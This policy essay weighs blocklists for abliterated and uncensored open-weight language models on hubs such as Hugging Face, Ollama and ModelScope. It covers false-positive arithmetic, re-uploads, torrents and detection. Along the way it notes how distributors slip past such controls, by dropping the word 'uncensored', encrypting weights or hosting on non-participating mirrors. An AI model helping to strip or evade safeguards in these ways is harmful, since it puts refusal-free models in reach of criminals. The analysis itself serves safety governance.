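Suppose a hub has 3,000,000 repositories and wants to find 6,500 of them. The first number is Hugging Face's total, rounded up, and the second is the number of models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or similar in July. Suppose the test catches 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. All four numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either rate for a blocklist.

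The test correctly flags 6,500 × 0.95 = 6,175 models. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 2,993,500, which is 29,935. About 17 percent of the 36,110 flags are correct. If the false-positive rate were 0.01 percent, there would be about 299 false flags, and about 95 percent of all flags would be correct.

In general, with N repositories, T targets, a catch rate c and a false-positive rate f:

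share of flags that are right = Tc ÷ (Tc + (N − T)f)

The number of targets has a large effect. With the other assumptions unchanged, the table also shows a ban on 100 copies of one model and a ban on a whole family the size of Mistral 7B's.

| Targets | Correct flags | Right at a 1% false-positive rate | Right at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 6,500 | 6,175 | 17% | 95% |
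| 17,500 | 16,625 | 36% | 98% |

A narrow ban needs a much more accurate test than a broad one, but it also requires the hardest comparisons, because the permitted relatives of a listed model closely resemble it.

The available tests can't show which column is realistic. modelDNA made no false matches in 107 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 percent. At that rate, the hub in the main example would get nearly 84,000 false flags, and only 7 percent of its flags would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error. Even if every pair of models counted as independent, this would require about 245 unrelated models. The error rate is harder to measure because there are few model families, although their small number also makes a blocklist easier to maintain.

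False matches between models would also cluster, although the formula might suggest an even spread. If a test wrongly matched a listed model to a popular permitted base, it would probably flag most of that base's derivatives too, perhaps 17,500 at once. A hub could correct all of those errors by exempting that one base, whereas an antivirus company that wrongly flags thousands of unrelated programs may have to fix them one by one.

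People could check the flags before the hub removes anything. At ten minutes each, 36,110 flags would take one person about three years of full-time work, and the 6,474 flags at the lower error rate would take about half a year. A large hub could afford this, but ten minutes may not be enough to decide whether a fine-tune is hazardous.

### Who could apply a list

Hugging Face is the obvious place to start a blocklist because it has the largest collection of models and can read every public file on its site. The UK AI Security Institute expects the main barrier to model tracing more generally to be getting distribution platforms to integrate the techniques.

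Hugging Face could also focus on the people who compress models. Garcia and colleagues found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed versions of them. At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, but three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed versions. One of the three takes requests from users and has published about 2,900. If these three accounts checked the blocklist before compressing a model, they could stop about half of the compressed copies until other accounts took over the work.

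Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, has its own registry of downloadable models. Garcia and colleagues examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models and found that 43 percent mention Ollama in their instructions and 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A blocklist at Hugging Face alone would leave Ollama's copies available. Ollama uses GGUF files, which modelDNA can read, so a similar check is technically possible there. ModelScope, a Chinese hub, would have to agree to a list that might consist mostly of Chinese models.

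Companies that run models for customers could check the weights on their own servers against a blocklist, but some of them sell access to models that don't refuse requests. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a service that offers an altered GLM-5.3 through a web page and has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its co-founder says that defenders need to imitate attackers. Another company, Venice.ai, commissioned its own uncensored version of a Mistral model, and other people made 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. Companies like these are unlikely to take part in a voluntary blocklist.

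Cloud companies rent out the machines that the largest models need. MacCarthy wants them to enforce a ban, but they don't normally inspect what customers store. They would have to scan private files, and a customer could encrypt the weights until shortly before using them. Cloud companies could more easily check the models in their own public catalogs.

American law offers a faster way to withdraw a closed model than an open one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required export licenses before foreigners could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access. The National Law Review reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional safeguards. A similar letter to Hugging Face might stop downloads of an open-weight model but would not affect existing copies. A 2025 rule on exporting model weights covers advanced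 closed models, but the department has said it won't enforce the rule.

### Copies after a removal

Some copies of removed models remain available. For example, CivArchive still listed image models after Civitai had taken them down. When Hugging Face removed an abliterated GLM-5.3 in October, a similar model stayed up. Neither case shows that anyone uploaded the removed files again. Civitai's blocked uploads are better evidence that people try to re-upload removed models, although they concern image models made for one illegal purpose.

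The best evidence on language models comes from one of the three large accounts that Garcia and colleagues studied. The account had published 936 compressed models and disappeared from Hugging Face after they collected their data. They say that copies persist elsewhere, but don't count them or say who removed the account. The account had converted other people's models, so anyone could repeat the work as long as the originals were online. Nobody appears to have published how many removed language models came back in 2026, or how quickly.

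People sharing a file by torrent send pieces of it directly to one another, so there is no hosting company that could refuse the file. Anyone who wants it still has to find the torrent, and enough people have to keep sharing it. A model with a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each is about 500 gigabytes, which takes about 11 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. These inconveniences would deter some people, but they wouldn't stop a determined group.

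A shared list would at least make it harder for files to move between participating hubs. If Hugging Face and ModelScope used the same entries, an uploader refused by one could not upload the same file to the other. A mirror that did not participate could still host every listed model, and might advertise that it did.

### How models reach the list

Antivirus companies learn about new malware largely from reports sent by their customers' computers. Customers agree to send these reports because they want the company to know about infections. People who download a hazardous model on purpose don't want anyone to know, so their computers send no reports.

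A blocklist for model weights would depend on user reports, searches by researchers and scans by hubs. People mostly report what they can recognize, so an uploader who omits words such as "uncensored" may attract no attention. Garcia and colleagues searched for 55 terms, examined all the models of 15 prolific accounts and collected 17,727 candidates. A language model classified about 30 percent of these as unrelated, but they did not check its accuracy by hand.

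*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. Only 16.5 percent of the uncensored models carried a "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which the study treats as a sign that the hub had flagged them for breaking its rules. The label marks sensitive content, which is not the same as hazard, so this figure is weak evidence about how well moderation works.

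Hubs have one advantage over antivirus companies because they can see every public file on their own site, including files nobody has reported. After a model goes on the list, a hub can search everything it already holds for related models.

New model families are easier to notice than new copies, because developers announce them and government testers examine them. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release. That is fast for a 21-page technical report, but a blocklist would need to be updated sooner, since anyone could have downloaded the weights in the meantime. Copies also spread quickly. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. A developer could supply its model's fingerprint in advance, but a developer that considered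 its model too hazardous to host would presumably not release the model.

### Whether slower access is worth having

The UK AI Security Institute says that nobody can roll back an open-weight release, but that ending downloads can still slow its spread. Casper and colleagues agree that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

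Garcia and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that convenience affects the use of uncensored models. The number of new GitHub applications using these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama made such models easier to install, and before Heretic sharply increased the supply in November. The rise and its acceleration may only reflect growing interest in AI, but if people respond to convenience, removing models from the sites where they are easiest to get should reduce their use.

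The same study also supports the skeptics. It concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability, because compressed copies remain on other accounts and sites. That conclusion applies to removing single files. A hub that compared weights could also find the compressed copies on its own site, but it still couldn't remove copies from Ollama or a torrent.

Blocking also hinders defenders. When an autonomous AI attack hit Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used a Chinese model in its defense because American models' guardrails got in the way (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Woodward, too, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of removing safeguards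 don't outweigh the risks and points out that developers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the foundations for abliteration, wants a middle course that lets people customize models without removing every safeguard.

Garcia and colleagues classed a quarter of the 1,643 GitHub applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A hub that blocked the underlying models would inconvenience the developers of both kinds of application, and it couldn't tell from the weights which kind a model was used in.

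The value of delay depends on the hazard. Many cybercriminals choose whatever tool is easiest to get, so a list that stopped half of them could prevent much harm even if the rest found a mirror. With biological weapons, a single person with a copy could cause a catastrophe. Delay might still help, because an amateur who needs a model's guidance may also be less persistent in searching for one, but a list that stopped 95 percent of such people would be much less reassuring than it would be for cybercrime.
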